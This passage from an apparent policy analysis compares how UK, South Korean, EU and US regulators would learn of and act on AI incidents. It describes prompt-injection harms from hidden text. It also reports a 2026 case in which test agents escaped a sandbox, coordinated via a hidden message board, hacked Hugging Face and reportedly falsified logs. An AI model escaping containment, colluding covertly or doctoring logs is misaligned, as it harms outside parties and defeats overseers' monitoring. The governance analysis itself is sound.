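New York's law has largely the same scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, but a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. Under the statutory text, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't delay the deadline by postponing a formal decision. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

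Suppose a man with chest pain waits three weeks because the clinic's AI assistant marked his referral as routine, and he has a heart attack. In the EU, this is a serious incident. In California and New York, it counts as an incident only if a model that obeys a stranger's hidden text is out of control. Legislators more likely had in mind a model that acts against everybody's instructions, though one could argue that the clinic's assistant is out of control too, since the clinic no longer decides what it does. The misdirected payments, the leaked data and the toasters would almost certainly not count in either state.

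A developer also cannot report a failure it does not know about. The clinic may complain to the company that sold it the assistant, and that company may blame its own software and never contact the developer.

### The UK

The ICO would probably learn of the data leak, because the telecoms company would have to report it within 72 hours. The FCA would hear from any bank that considered its own incident major. The new common rules on operational incidents would not yet apply in February. The MHRA would hear from the maker of the clinic's assistant only if the assistant counts as a medical device, and a program that ranks patients by urgency probably does. Ofcom might hear nothing, because a chatbot leaking data does not interrupt phone service.

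The DRCF's members could share information but could not make one another investigate. The ICO has the best power to question the developer. Section 142 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets it demand information from any person when investigating a suspected breach of data protection law, although enforcing the demand in California could be slow. The CMA could ask questions if it suspected a breach of consumer law. Either might get the developer to repair the model, but neither could order a repair just because the model endangers patients.

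### South Korea

The science ministry might learn of part of the incident through cybersecurity law rather than through the AI Basic Act. The telecoms company is an online service provider, so it would have to report the leak within 24 hours if hidden instructions count as hacking. That seems likely when somebody uses them to steal data, but less so when a seller uses them to mislead a shopping agent. The bank might tell its supervisor under the voluntary guidelines, and the clinic might tell the medical authorities, but neither report would automatically reach the ministry.

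Once the ministry suspected that the developer had failed to manage its model's risks, Article 40 of the AI Basic Act would let it demand documents, inspect premises, and order the developer to stop or correct the violation. This would give the ministry real power over the model, but the fine for disobeying is very small, and the grace period could still be running in February 2027.

### The European Union

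The AI Office is the regulator most likely to connect the reports. The developer must report serious incidents to it, and under Article 89 the companies that build on the model can complain to it about breaches of the Act. From December 2027, national authorities that receive incident reports about high-risk systems will also have to notify the Commission immediately. The bank and the clinic will still report some incidents only under financial or medical device law, so the AI Office won't receive every report.

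The Commission can then demand documents under Article 91, examine the model under Article 92, and have the developer restrict or withdraw it under Article 93. It is still doubtful whether the risk is systemic, because small, weak models also follow hidden instructions. However, the case is somewhat stronger here than for the update that left out exceptions. A bank lets an agent make payments only because the model is capable, and that same capability allows a line of hidden text to cause a theft.

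Article 93 also helps because it explicitly requires a serious concern about systemic risk for orders to reduce risks, but does not repeat that condition for withdrawal. The Commission might therefore argue that it can withdraw a harmful model without settling the question. A developer would surely contest this in court.

### The United States

Federal sector rules would require reports of some of the worst cases. A bank has 36 hours to tell its federal supervisor about a computer incident that materially disrupts its business, and a device maker usually has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury. No agency is required to combine these reports. The FTC comes closest, because its Consumer Sentinel database pools consumers' complaints from many sources and lets law enforcement agencies search them. Complaints about payments, phone companies and shopping could all end up there,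 but a patient who doesn't know why his appointment came late would have no reason to file one.

The FTC and state attorneys general can make the developer answer questions under general consumer law. To force the developer to change the model, they would have to show that it had acted unfairly or deceptively, for example by advertising that its model resists hidden instructions when its own tests showed the opposite. The FTC can issue an order after its own proceedings or go to court, and state attorneys general usually go to court. The reporting rules in California and New York don't give the offices that receive incident reports the power to withdraw a model.

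### The results

| | UK | South Korea | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it? | ICO (UK GDPR, Art. 33); FCA, if major for one bank (Payment Services Regulations, reg. 99); MHRA, if a device is involved (Medical Devices Regulations 2002) | Science ministry, for hacking (Network Act, Art. 48-3); privacy regulator (Personal Information Protection Act, Art. 34) | AI Office (AI Act, Arts. 55 and 89) | Banking agencies, if severe for one bank (12 CFR Part 53 and parallel rules); FDA, if a device is involved (21 CFR Part 803); perhaps California and New York (SB 53, § 22757.13; RAISE Act, § 1422) |
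| Who can connect the reports? | Nobody has the duty; forum members may compare notes within limits (e.g. Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, ss. 348–349) | Nobody has the full set; the national AI committee could coordinate (AI Basic Act, Art. 7) | AI Office, for reports that reach it (Arts. 55 and 89) | Nobody has the duty; the FTC can compare complaints (15 U.S.C. § 46) |
| Who can compel answers from the developer? | ICO, on personal data (Data Protection Act 2018, s. 142); CMA, on consumer law (Consumer Rights Act 2015, Sch. 5) | Science ministry (AI Basic Act, Art. 40) | Commission (Arts. 91–92) | FTC (15 U.S.C. § 57b-1); state attorneys general (e.g. California Government Code, § 11181) |
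| Who can order a correction or withdrawal? | ICO and CMA, only for breaches of their own laws (Data Protection Act 2018, s. 149; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, Part 3) | Science ministry, if the developer broke its safety duties (Arts. 32 and 40) | Commission (Art. 93) | FTC or a court, for unfair or deceptive conduct (15 U.S.C. §§ 45, 53); state courts (e.g. California Business and Professions Code, § 17203) |

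These answers depend heavily on how much computation was used to train the model. Below 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have no duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act or South Korea's rules for high-performance models. Below 10²⁵, the developer would normally be exempt from the EU's incident reporting duty as well.

### Information gateways

Before regulators compare reports, they have to check whether they are allowed to share them. In Britain, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 generally forbids the FCA to disclose confidential information about a company without consent, and an official who does so commits a crime. The CMA, Ofcom and the ICO have similar restrictions. These rules are useful because companies would be far less open with a regulator that passed on their secrets.

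Information gateways let the FCA disclose confidential information when this helps it do its own job. They also let it help certain other authorities do theirs, but only where regulations list the authority and the function. A summary that doesn't identify anyone is not confidential, so the FCA could freely tell Ofcom that it had 400 complaints about AI agents and hidden text. The most important fact is the developer's name, which would let Ofcom match those complaints to its own. That name might be confidential, in which case the FCA would need a gateway to share it.

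The American frontier laws permit California and New York to share incident reports but do not require it, and they differ on who may receive them. California may send reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. New York may send them to "other governmental entities", which seems to include other states.

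Keshav Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share its reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This is practical, partly because New York put its AI office inside the state's financial regulator. The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Officials there could begin sharing reports without building a new system or waiting for legislators.

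A secure platform could also help with confidentiality. New York exempts the reports from its own public records law, but it cannot change other states' records laws, so the states that receive the reports would need their own rules or a binding agreement. The larger limit is that a platform for frontier reports would carry only those that developers must make, which would cover a stolen model or a catastrophe but not 400 misdirected payments.

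California's first annual public report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Both must be anonymised and aggregated, so a hospital or a banking supervisor will not be able to tell from these reports which model to check either.

### A danger inside the laboratory

Suppose the developer notices the problem in January, before any customer has the new version. During a test, copies of the model hide instructions for one another in files, escape their closed environment and break into another company's computers. There is no bank customer, patient, subscriber or shopper to complain.

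Most sector regulators have no legal basis to act in this case. The FCA, the PRA and the American banking agencies cannot act because no firm they regulate is using the model. The MHRA and the FDA cannot act because no medical device is involved, and Ofcom cannot because no online service is involved. The CMA could act only if the developer misled consumers with false promises about its testing. The ICO could act if the developer mishandled personal data, or if the break-in exposed some, but not because the model is dangerous.

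A similar incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack.

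Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured. The law also excludes deception, but only during a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking. That exclusion is narrower than KQED reports when it says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local says the agents also falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. If this also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, one could reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the incident.

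The 24-hour rule would not have helped, because it applies only when an event that poses an imminent risk also qualifies as a critical safety incident.

SB 53 gives the state some information about what happens inside laboratories. Every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office, whereas in New York the state must agree to the change. A summary of a risk assessment is also not a report of a specific incident. Employees can report some dangers, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation.

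General law covered more of the case than AI law did. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and said it might have violated state and federal law (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then issued a subpoena and, on 16 November, sued OpenAI. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

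The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old, broad laws. One prohibits unfair competition, including misleading claims, and the other lets officials act against a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says that it has cooperated constructively and that every major laboratory faces the same problem.

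The case shows that general law can apply where no specific duty exists, but that it is an uncertain substitute for one. The claim about misleading statements is possible because OpenAI had publicly promised careful testing. If a developer had made no such promise, Bonta would have to rely more on nuisance law, and it's hard to predict how a court would apply that to software. Computer crime laws are also hard to apply, because they generally require that a person intended the unauthorised access.

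The EU is better placed because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can be before release. The EU's duties apply most clearly to a new version of a model already on sale in Europe, and less clearly to one the developer keeps for research. South Korea's safety duties probably don't cover an unreleased foreign model with no Korean users.

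Britain has no equivalent duty on developers. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 could in principle apply to an AI laboratory there, because it requires employers to protect people they don't employ from health and safety risks that their work creates. This duty would apply more naturally to a model that disrupts a hospital than to one that steals test answers. No inspector appears to have used it this way.

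Some of the American gap may close. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A proposed second RAISE Act would let New York examine how companies develop models and require independent audits (StateScoop, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

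California's Office of Emergency Services objects that SB 53 was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is fair, since an office that receives hundreds of reports about failed tests may miss the dangerous one. But a legislature could require a report whenever a model gets into someone else's computers without permission, whether or not anyone has been hurt. That rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.
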